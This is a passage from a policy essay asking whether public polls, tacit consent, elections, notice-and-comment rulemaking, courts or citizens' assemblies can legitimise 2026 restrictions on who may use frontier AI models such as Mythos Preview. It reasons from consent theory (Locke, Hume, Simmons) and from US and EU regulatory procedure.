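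A government could fix these problems by holding a referendum in which it named the model, explained the alternatives and promised to follow the result. People who voted yes could then fairly be said to have consented, but the majority would need some other reason to bind those who voted no.

### A week's lodging and a ship at sea

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gave such a reason. Locke thought people were naturally free, so nobody could come under a government's power without their own consent. Once they had agreed to form a community, each of them was bound by what the majority decided. Otherwise the community could hardly act, since illness, business and conflicting interests make unanimity almost impossible. The majority's power therefore depends on everyone having first agreed to join. This is a problem for treating a poll as a decision, because nobody agreed to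 let 1,690 respondents decide for them.

Most people never explicitly join a state. Locke argued that they consent tacitly by enjoying anything within a government's territory, whether they own land, take "a lodging only for a week" or merely travel on the highway, and that they must obey its laws for as long as they do so. By similar reasoning, someone who opens a Claude account accepts Anthropic's rules for as long as they keep using it.

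In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume (1748) replied that staying in a country shows consent only if a person thinks they have a choice. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot realistically leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and doesn't accept the captain's authority just by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

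Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it had very rarely existed. In the English Revolution of 1688, by his count, a majority of about 700 men changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of the ten million went along with it willingly, but he asked whether anyone had left the matter to their choice. A poll in 1689 might have found a large majority for the new king, but it would not have shown that the public had been given a choice.

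Hume also noticed that people may approve of a ruler because they think he already has a right to rule. Similarly, some of the Americans who wanted the government to have the final say on AI safety may have been describing what they assumed governments do. Their answers would then be evidence of authority the government already had, so they could not be the source of that authority.

### When silence counts

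Simmons accepted that people can consent by saying nothing. In his example, the chairman of a company moves a board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed to the new time, because they knew that he was asking, how they could object and when their chance to object would end. Objecting was also easy and would have done them little harm. If objectors had to cut off an arm, their silence would not count as consent.

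The public's silence about Mythos Preview would clearly meet only the last of these tests. People could complain with little trouble, and they could always write to Anthropic, but the company was announcing a decision and had not asked for objections or set a date for them. The June directive met the tests less well, since Fable's users learned of it as their access ended.

*Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) proposes defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Applied to a single decision, this definition would erase most of the difference between consent and acquiescence. It may work better for a whole political system that people have lived with for years and had many chances to oppose. A restriction that lasted 18 days gave people little time to organise dissent.

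Simmons argued that living in a country does not amount to consent, even if the government formally asks every young adult to choose between staying and leaving. People who left could take their savings and books, but most would have to leave behind what they value most, such as home, family and friends. He concluded that leaving might always require people to give up too much for staying to count as consent.

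Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a country, so a customer who stays with one may come closer to consenting than a citizen who stays. Puryear, who defends consent by residence, once entered a port terminal in Barbados after reading on a sign that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in because he wanted to see the city, with no particular intention of agreeing to a search, but he thinks he consented anyway. Simmons had required consent to be intentional, so the two disagree about this case.

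Their disagreement matters little for polls, which give no such notice. It matters more for terms of service. If a company says clearly, before customers pay, that it may withdraw a model for security reasons, those who pay anyway have probably accepted that risk. But a clause buried in a long document gives much worse notice than a prominent sign, and even a good notice from Anthropic would cover only what Anthropic does. It also couldn't bind people who were never customers, such as those whom Anthropic kept out of Mythos.

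### What an election can authorise

Even if hardly anyone has consented, restrictions might still rest on authorisation. Some philosophers have tried to derive consent from elections. John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replied that the average person probably votes with little awareness of consenting to anything. A vote usually shows that the voter approves of a candidate, so, like a poll answer, it expresses an attitude rather than consent.

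Authorisation works because the procedure binds winners and losers alike and the losers can try again, whether or not the voter has any such thought. In a representative system, voters choose legislators, who pass a statute that gives an official a power. The further the official's decision is from anything the legislators discussed, the less the voters' original choice explains it.

The Fable directive had the best formal authorisation of the 2026 restrictions, because it rested on powers that Congress had granted, but it was arguably the worst explained. Nobody has named a particular statute behind the executive order or the request to OpenAI, and Anthropic's April list of partners was not an act of government.

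Saying that the public consented through its representatives in some looser sense does not show that it consented, because any ruler could claim to represent his people. Simmons quotes Jeremy Bentham's reply to an English judge who had said that the laws had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom. Bentham imagined the ruler of Morocco telling his people that they too were bound only by laws with their virtual consent, because he was their virtual representative.

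### Is it enough that a restriction works?

In *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2004) writes that government action needs justification when it goes against the preferences or interests of the people it affects. He distinguishes two ways of justifying power in a democracy, an input-oriented argument that appeals to what the people collectively prefer and an output-oriented one that appeals to their common interests, whatever they prefer.

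Polls are useful evidence about preferences even when they are not consent. If 80% of a country opposed vetted access after hearing the case for it, an official would find it hard to make an input-oriented argument for the policy. But preferences are hard to combine because, as Scharpf (1998) argues in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, talk of "the people" in the singular hides groups whose interests may conflict. For example, a bank's security team that gets Mythos and a microbiologist whose questions Fable blocks are both members of the public, but they may want different restrictions.

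The output-oriented case for restrictions rests on their results. If general access to Mythos would have let criminals shut down hospitals, limiting access served nearly everyone, including people who would have voted against the limit. Hume justified obedience in much the same way, arguing that society could not survive without it.

It is hard to check whether a restriction prevented an attack, because no attack follows a pointless restriction either. The company and the government also hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the model was. Scharpf did not think good intentions were enough. He argued that in a nation state both kinds of argument rest on institutions that make those in government depend on the people they govern. On that view, an official can appeal to the common interest partly because voters can remove the official's boss if the appeal turns out to be false, whereas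 nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) added a category for what happens between the preferences and the results, which she called "throughput." It includes how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process is. She was writing about the European Union, but the category fits the White House framework well. Even if the framework prevented attacks and matched what most Americans want, its secrecy would still count against it.

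### The case that a company needs nobody's consent

All of this assumes that the public has something to consent to, which is doubtful when a company merely withholds its own product. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area that belongs to the person consenting. Before April, no member of the public had a right to use Mythos, so Anthropic took nothing from them by withholding it.

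The argument is stronger when restricting the model is compared with never building it. If Anthropic had decided in 2025 that Mythos would be too dangerous and had not trained it, nobody would think the company had needed a public vote. People who could not use Mythos in April were hardly worse off than if it had never been trained. If the company had needed their consent to restrict access, they could also have refused, forcing it to supply a tool that its own staff believed might help someone attack a power station. Few people would accept that rule for a chemical supplier or a locksmith.

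The fact that a decision affects people does not mean they should have a say in it. Robert Nozick made this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice greatly affects all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

This argument seems right about the simplest case, in which a company keeps a new model from everyone, but most of the restrictions of 2026 were more complicated.

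A product may become necessary, which complicates the question of consent. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that access to frontier models is becoming necessary for effective political participation, because how well citizens can reason about public questions increasingly depends on which model they can run. The paper is an opinion piece without data on voters, and people voted without such models before 2022. The case is stronger for work, where a programmer may lose contracts to a rival with a better model, and strongest for defence against cyberattacks. Once attackers have a tool that finds hidden software flaws, a hospital needs a comparable tool to find them first, even if it never wanted AI.

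A supplier owes people more when they need what it provides. The only pharmacist on an island, for example, is less free than a baker to turn away a family she dislikes. But she does not need the islanders' consent each time she refuses someone morphine. She owes them fair rules, reasons, and a way to challenge bad decisions. In April, Mythos was too new for anyone to depend on it, so the argument from necessity was weaker then than it may be in a few years.

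A company that admits some customers and not others can also put those it excludes at a disadvantage. Suppose the baker supplies only one of two cafés on the same street. The other café is worse off than if she had baked nothing, because its rival has her bread. Similarly, a software firm outside Project Glasswing could have to compete with firms that had used Mythos to repair their products.

Choosing members can draw a company into politics, even if it tries to choose well. One rule would be to admit governments and firms whose security helps to protect democracy. Anthropic would then have to decide which countries were democratic enough, which faction to recognise when two claimed to be the government, and what to do about an ally that was becoming authoritarian. A simpler rule would be to admit credible defenders first. An American company might think first of the firms whose software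 Americans use most, while someone in a smaller country might think of their own government's cybersecurity agency.

These difficulties support using outside criteria and an independent body to apply them. They don't show that Anthropic should have admitted everyone. A government regulator would face the same choices, including how to define a credible defender, but people could at least challenge its definition through public institutions.

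The Stimson Center objects to restricting access at all, arguing that it concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies and draws attention and money away from repairing weak systems. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models lag the frontier by six to nine months, so a model like Mythos would soon be available to anyone. Mythos also finds flaws faster than people can patch them, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget.

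The same estimate can support a temporary limit, because six months is valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic donated money and computing credits to help them do so. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its argument is much stronger against permanent vetting, which would keep power concentrated after the defenders' head start had ended. Open release also has a consent problem, because someone whose clinic is attacked with a freely available model never agreed to its release.

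### Publishing the reasons

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, Abiri (2026) argues that a company can't make up for a lack of consent just by explaining itself in detail. He discusses the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. He praises its seriousness, but says that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. He also worries that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

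Abiri's distinction between transparency and authorisation concerns how Claude behaves, but it also applies to decisions about who may use a model. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview and explained the limit on access, which let people criticise the decision but gave them no power over it.

The baker example is also an objection to Abiri's argument. Companies make decisions about their products all the time without democratic authorisation, and only something like necessity or great market power would explain why AI should be different. The June episode also shows that moving a decision to elected officials doesn't guarantee a better process, since the public learned more about the directive from Anthropic than from the government that issued it. Abiri could reply that he wants public institutions in which people take part, and that a cabinet secretary issuing a directive by letter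 is a poor example of this.

### Why a government order is different

A company's freedom to choose its customers is not enough to justify a refusal that the state requested or required. If a shopkeeper turns a customer away at a police officer's request, the customer can fairly ask for the officer's reasons. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 before the government asked for a limited one, so its freedom not to sell explains little about that restriction. That freedom explains Anthropic's original list much better. The reported July requirement that officials approve the lists is an intermediate case, because a company may still want to exclude the same people.

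A formal order goes further than a company's refusal to sell. Anthropic wanted to supply Fable and its customers wanted to use it, so the directive overrode both. A company already has the right to withhold its own product, but the commerce secretary needed a law that gave him power over Fable and a reason strong enough to justify using it. An order can also cover every supplier at once, whereas people refused by one company may find another.

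A government can claim a duty to protect strangers that a company can't, since this protection is one of the main reasons for having a government. Buyers and sellers may be happy with a deal that puts a stranger's bank account at risk, so a government order restricting the deal may be justified even when both of them object. But the government can't use the company's excuse that it was only deciding what to do with its own property.

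### People with no vote

The Fable directive was aimed at people in the United States and abroad who could not vote in elections for the government that issued it. According to the Indian Express, it seemed after comments by Dean Ball, a former White House official, that users might have to prove their citizenship.

Locke held that foreigners who live under a government must obey its laws, but do not become members of the society by doing so. Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country, already knowing its laws, comes closer to real tacit consent than anyone else. A Canadian engineer who moved to Seattle might therefore have accepted American law in general, including the power to control exports. But if she had stayed in Toronto, she would not even have travelled on American highways, which Locke counted as tacit consent, and no theory of tacit consent to the American government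 would apply to her.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin asked who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. A vote can't settle this, because someone must first decide who gets to vote. As a natural answer, Goodin offered the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, wherever they live.

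Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. Releasing Mythos to everyone would affect anyone whom criminals attack with it, while restricting it to approved organisations would affect everyone left out. Nobody can therefore list the eligible voters until the result is known, and the result depends on who votes. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most important questions means almost everyone on Earth. He was willing to accept this in principle, but he also discussed more modest substitutes, such as limiting what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

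Other philosophers have tried to make the principle more manageable. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. That would give a hospital relying on Fable more say than someone who used it once to plan a holiday, but everyone's stake would be very hard to measure. A narrower rival principle includes only people whom a decision legally binds. It would include the engineer in Seattle, who lives under American law, but probably not the one in Toronto, because the directive gave orders to Anthropic and not to her.

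Governments have a strong argument against giving foreigners a vote, because a state can't keep a weapon from an enemy if it needs the enemy's permission. Countries have also long controlled exports without asking importers for consent. But the directive applied equally to Britons and Russians, even though British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards. Foreigners could also have a say without having a vote. Allied governments could get advance warning and a chance to object, and users abroad could get an explanation and time to move their work elsewhere.

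Foreign governments that wanted Mythos needed the approval of Anthropic, a private company, which had given some of them access by early June. If the July reports were right, Anthropic's choices then needed the US government's approval. Voters in Portugal, for example, could hold their own government responsible for failing to get access, but could not hold Anthropic or the US government responsible for refusing it.

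Countries in this position can look for another supplier, and the Stimson Center expects some to choose Chinese models. The threat of switching gives them a little influence over American policy, at least if the alternative is good enough to make the threat believable. Renting a different hosted model would not end their dependence, since a Chinese company or the Chinese government could cut them off too. A model with open weights would be safer in this respect, provided the country had the computers to run it.

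## Which legal channels let the public speak before a restriction takes effect?

Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments, a process called notice and comment. Anyone can comment, including people outside the United States, who cannot vote for the officials who restrict American AI models. None of the 2026 restrictions on who may use a model went through this process.

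### From proposal to court

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing the proposed rule and naming the law that authorises it. Anyone can then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider them, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. It must publish the final rule with an explanation, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

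The agency does not have to do what most commenters want, so commenting is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder. But a person harmed by the final rule can sue. A court can make the agency start again if nobody could have foreseen the rule from the proposal. It can also set the rule aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important objection or gave reasons that the evidence contradicts.

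Suppose the Commerce Department had proposed in January that only Americans could use a model as strong as Mythos. Anthropic could have replied that it had no reliable way to check nationality, and a hospital in Leeds could have asked for three months to move its work elsewhere. Officials might have gone ahead anyway, but they would have known that the rule was likely to cut off Americans too.

The Act binds only agencies. Anthropic did not have to invite public comment on its April list of partners. Nor did the president have to for Executive Order 14409, because the Supreme Court does not treat the president as an agency under the Act. Even for agencies, the notice-and-comment requirement doesn't apply to a rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", and an agency can skip it for good cause, such as an emergency.

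Export controls have a broader exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts officials' actions under it from notice and comment, and from the part of the 1946 Act that people normally use to challenge an agency in court. Officials must still notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, so a few legislators may learn of a new rule before the public does.

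### A letter to one company

Just Security explains that the 2018 Act also lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence, without issuing a rule. The department has done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June directive took the same form. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

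Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that the letter cited. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground seems a poor fit for the letter, which also covered Britons and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

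The Act requires officials to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes a notice and comment period. In November 2018, Commerce asked for comments on a list of candidates that included neural networks and natural language processing. The government could argue that this gave the public its chance to comment, although the request came three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, when hardly anyone can have been thinking about chatbots that could break into web browsers.

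Lawyers also disagree about whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export, since only the model's answers cross the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the letter fits the existing definitions badly, partly because Commerce has said that potential access to a controlled technology does not count as releasing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, accepts that the department's powers look broad at first glance but considers their use on AI models unsettled. A comment period would have brought out these objections before anyone lost access.

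Lutnick's second letter eased the restriction on 26 June, but outsiders had no more say in who regained access to Mythos than they'd had when access was first restricted.

### When Commerce did ask

Two years earlier, another part of the Commerce Department had asked the public about access to models. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on communications policy, to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gave people 30 days to comment, until 27 March.

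NTIA counted 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362, possibly because it counted before the agency removed duplicates. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open models to encryption software and argued that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, said that open weights helped people develop safety tools. Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and researchers from Stanford and Princeton also commented. Most of these commenters write such letters as part of their jobs. However, the Open Source Initiative campaigns for openness and chose which responses to call compelling, so its list is weak evidence about the other 300 or so.

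NTIA's July 2024 report was close to what these commenters wanted. It advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials were to track how long open models took to match closed ones, develop benchmarks, and keep access restrictions as a later option. How much the comments influenced the report is hard to tell, because NTIA hadn't published a draft to compare it with. The report wasn't binding, but NTIA asked for public comment before anyone had decided on a restriction, which the government did not do in 2026.

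The government next invited public comment after it had already issued a rule. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A company would need a licence to send such a model's weights abroad, and officials would refuse by default except for 18 friendly countries. The model controls applied to copies of the weights, so they would not have stopped people abroad from using a chatbot.

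It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. It took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, according to the official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. But companies did not have to meet most of its requirements until 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. The record lists 67 comments.

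The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip companies, accepted export controls as an important security tool but urged the bureau to revisit this rule. The Cato Institute argued in a published comment that America benefits when its models are used worldwide, because developers learn from the usage data. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Republican senators and EU officials among the other critics. Most of them could have reached the administration without filing a public comment.

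On 13 May, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, as critics had wanted (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The comment period still had two days left, and Trump's choice to lead the bureau had told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule, so the change of president probably mattered more than the 67 comments.

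### Comments on a rule already in force

The withdrawn rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Five months earlier, the department had restricted two models through a private letter rather than a published rule.

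The repeal was part of a new rule about computing power. Companies based in China can't legally buy the most advanced American chips, so some rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides such companies with a large amount of computing power. The rule affects who can build a model, though it doesn't decide who may use a finished one. VOA reports that the rule may delay the next flagship models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot.

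The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already serve these customers need permission by 17 February to continue. That leaves officials four weeks to read the comments, decide whether the threshold is too low, and publish any correction.

Commenters may also be writing to the wrong office. According to the bureau's press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the bureau now says a 2023 rule had already banned much of this renting, although many companies had understood it to be legal. Comments might soften the new rule, but they can't give anyone a say before a ban that supposedly took effect three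 years ago.

One argument for acting before asking for public comment is that a proposal warns the companies it targets and gives them time to stock up. Whether the law allows the rule is a separate question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. Congress had not passed the bill when the bureau issued the rule.

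### Who writes in

Even a proper comment period may mostly serve companies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 1,700 comments on 40 fairly obscure US rules. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments, and public interest groups sent about 6%. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters asked for, and the researchers found no similar effect for other groups.

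That doesn't necessarily mean the agencies were biased, because companies often know things officials need to know, such as what a requirement would cost or whether it is technically possible. Anthropic's point about checking nationality is an example. But a person who has lost a useful tool also knows something officials need to know, and is much less likely to have a lawyer who reads the Federal Register.

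More comments don't necessarily mean more public input. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and it went on to repeal the rule. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that generated about 8.5 million of the fake comments in favor of repeal, and one college student had submitted more than 7 million against it.

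The same agency had moved the other way in 2015. After receiving nearly four million comments, it adopted stronger net neutrality rules than it had first proposed. President Obama had publicly asked for the stronger version before the final rule, so the comments may not have caused the change. As with the 2025 export rule, public pressure seems to work best when powerful people want the same thing.

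The evidence supports the objection that organised interests dominate public comment, at least for technical rules that few people hear about. But the objection is a weaker argument for skipping the comment period altogether, because companies still get meetings without one. Executives bargained over the June executive order and sent edits to the secret framework, and Morrison Foerster tells clients worried about the November rule that they can approach the agency directly or through trade associations. A public docket at least lets outsiders compare what companies asked for with what they got.

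Agencies could also do more to reach people who don't usually submit comments. They could post a plain-English notice of a proposed model restriction in the chatbot itself and ask questions that users can answer from experience, such as what work they would lose and how long they would need to replace it. These answers would give officials more useful information than additional copies of a form letter.

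### Europe's code of practice

The European Union gave outsiders a larger part in writing its rules for the most capable models. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code and invited companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. They could comment on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

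The text changed considerably between drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. Civil society groups objected that the code now made assessing harm to fundamental rights optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. Companies thought the drafts still demanded too much, and Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

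Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured big technology companies. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The separate workshops had some justification, because developers would have to follow the code and knew most about what they could do. But the workshops also let developers argue for weaker duties without their critics present.

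The code deals with access more directly than any of the American procedures did. Its examples of safety measures that developers might use include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually, and not making the weights downloadable at first. A developer could therefore cite a scheme like Project Glasswing as part of its compliance in Europe. Participants helped write these provisions, but the code lets the company choose the vetted users, and a European who wants access can't get it through the drafting process.

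### Bills, states and a pending threat to state laws

Unlike public comments or a voluntary code, a statute is authorised by elected representatives. The states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes any general restrictions on how people may use it. The Act doesn't let the state block a release, and it doesn't specify who should get access to a model.

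The public had several chances to speak before the California law took effect. In 2024, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they invited comments on a draft report before legislators settled on the narrower law. People who wanted the ban could see that the governor had vetoed it and could vote against him or his party.

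The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with duties like California's. Companies had lobbied against both original bills. The resulting laws leave access decisions with the developers, who have to disclose more about their models but don't need anyone's permission.

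State laws may not remain a reliable way for the public to influence AI companies. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directs the attorney general to sue states over AI laws that the federal government considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). The order also told White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state rules, with limits that an earlier draft lacked (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Such a law would also come from elected representatives, but Californians who wanted different rules would then have to persuade Congress instead of their state legislature.

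The bill in Congress that deals most directly with release is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, and fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. It would give the government the kind of authority that critics said was missing in June, and would bring about a public debate on how to use it. But the bill deals much more with whether a model is safe enough to release than with who should get it first.

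### Going to court

People who had no say in a restriction can sometimes challenge it in court after it is issued, and an emergency ruling can stop it from taking effect. The 2018 Act bars the usual kind of court challenge to export controls, but courts can probably still hear claims that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government told him he needed an export licence. He sued, arguing that computer code was speech. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they ruled. Bernstein's lawsuit helped bring about a change that a public comment might not have achieved,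 though it took years and he had lawyers willing to take on the government.

A lawsuit over a model like Fable would raise harder questions than Bernstein's did, because he was a person communicating ideas through a program he wrote, and courts haven't settled whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. If weights or answers do count, a licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Under the June letter, Anthropic had to apply for a licence, but the letter included no standard for getting one.

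Ordinary users would have trouble starting such a case. An American who lost Fable in June could show that the outage harmed her, but the government could reply that the directive covered only foreign nationals and that Anthropic had chosen to cut her off. The directive did cover a user in Canada, but in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning would probably defeat her claim.

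Anthropic was in a better position to sue and had already taken the government to court in March, after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. In June, it got its models back by negotiating. That was probably quicker than a full case, but no judge decided whether the directive was legal. A ruling would have been useful to anyone affected by the next directive.

### The midterms

The AI industry began spending on the November 2026 congressional elections more than a year before the vote. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes regulation it considers excessive, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group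 that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Both groups existed before Mythos was known outside Anthropic, and they mainly disagreed about how much to regulate AI and whether states could do it. A vote for one of their candidates is therefore poor evidence of what the voter thinks about vetted access, especially since the candidate also has positions on taxes, immigration and food prices.

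A ballot measure can put a single question to voters, and in about half the states citizens can propose one. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media agreed to back a joint proposal in California on protecting children who use chatbots. Campaigners could use the same process for a measure on vetted access, perhaps requiring companies to publish their criteria for admitting users. They would have to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures first, and a measure that passed couldn't override a federal export-control directive.

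## Could randomly chosen citizens decide who gets access?

A ballot measure gives every voter a say, but few will spend several days studying AI before voting. A citizens' assembly gives that work to a small group of residents, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have convened assemblies on abortion, voting systems and climate change, but apparently none on who may use an AI model.

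### From the question to the reply

An assembly starts with a question, usually from a government or parliament, and the wording matters as much as it does in a poll. "How can we keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands?" implies that somebody should restrict the model, while "Who should be able to use a model with strong hacking abilities, and when?" lets members recommend releasing it to everyone.

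The organisers then send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. People willing to come reply with details such as their age, sex, region and education. The organisers choose members from these volunteers by a second, stratified lottery, which has a fixed number of seats for each group. They normally pay members a fee and cover their travel, because people who work at weekends would otherwise struggle to take part.

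Over several weekends, members hear from experts and from people with a stake in the decision. They can question these witnesses and ask for others. Members do much of their discussion at small tables with a trained facilitator, who tries to stop the most confident people from doing all the talking. They then draft recommendations and vote on each one. Publishing the vote counts lets readers tell a narrow majority from a nearly unanimous vote.

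Finally, the authority replies to the recommendations. In a well-designed assembly, it promises at the start to answer each one publicly by a set date and to give reasons for any it rejects, but it does not promise to adopt them. Unless a law or a prior commitment gives the members more power, an assembly therefore ranks no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, because officials still decide whether to follow the members' advice.

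### Who turns up

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly don't reply. The organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, heard back from about 1,750 people willing to take part, and chose 110 of them in a second lottery. The volunteers are self-selected, and the second lottery can correct for this only on traits that the organisers ask about.

Suppose the organisers of a 100-member assembly on AI access invite 20,000 people. The figures in the table are invented, and each pair of rows divides the same 20,000 people in a different way.

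| Group | Invited | Share who accept | Volunteers | Seats in a plain lottery | Seats in proportion to the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 8,000 | 5.5% | 440 | 55 | 40 |
| Non-graduates | 12,000 | 3% | 360 | 45 | 60 |
| Follow AI news closely | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 50 | 20 |
| Don't follow it closely | 16,000 | 2.5% | 400 | 50 | 80 |

Suppose 800 people volunteer for a panel with 100 seats. A plain lottery among them would give graduates about 55 seats, although they make up 40% of the population. Reserving 40 seats for graduates and 60 for everyone else would match the population, but a graduate who volunteers would then have a 9% chance of a seat, compared with 17% for a non-graduate.

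If the organisers balance members only by education, about half will still be people who follow AI news closely, assuming such people are equally common among volunteers with and without degrees. To correct this, the organisers must ask on the reply form how closely volunteers follow AI news and reserve 80 seats for those who don't follow it closely. Britain's climate assembly similarly balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change.

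Even then, the people in those 80 seats come from the one in 40 who were willing to give up several weekends for an official process. They may trust officials more than the 39 who ignored the letter do, and the organisers can't ask those 39. Recruiters can also bypass random selection. In 2018, Ireland's assembly had to drop seven replacement members after a recruiter signed them up through acquaintances instead of knocking on randomly chosen doors.

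### A survey before and after

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Unlike members of an assembly, participants don't have to agree on anything or draft a report together, so hundreds of people can take part. The organisers publish how the answers changed and can compare the change with that of a control group who answered both surveys without meeting.

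Discussion can change answers a lot. When Texas electricity companies ran a series of these polls with their customers in the late 1990s, the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%.

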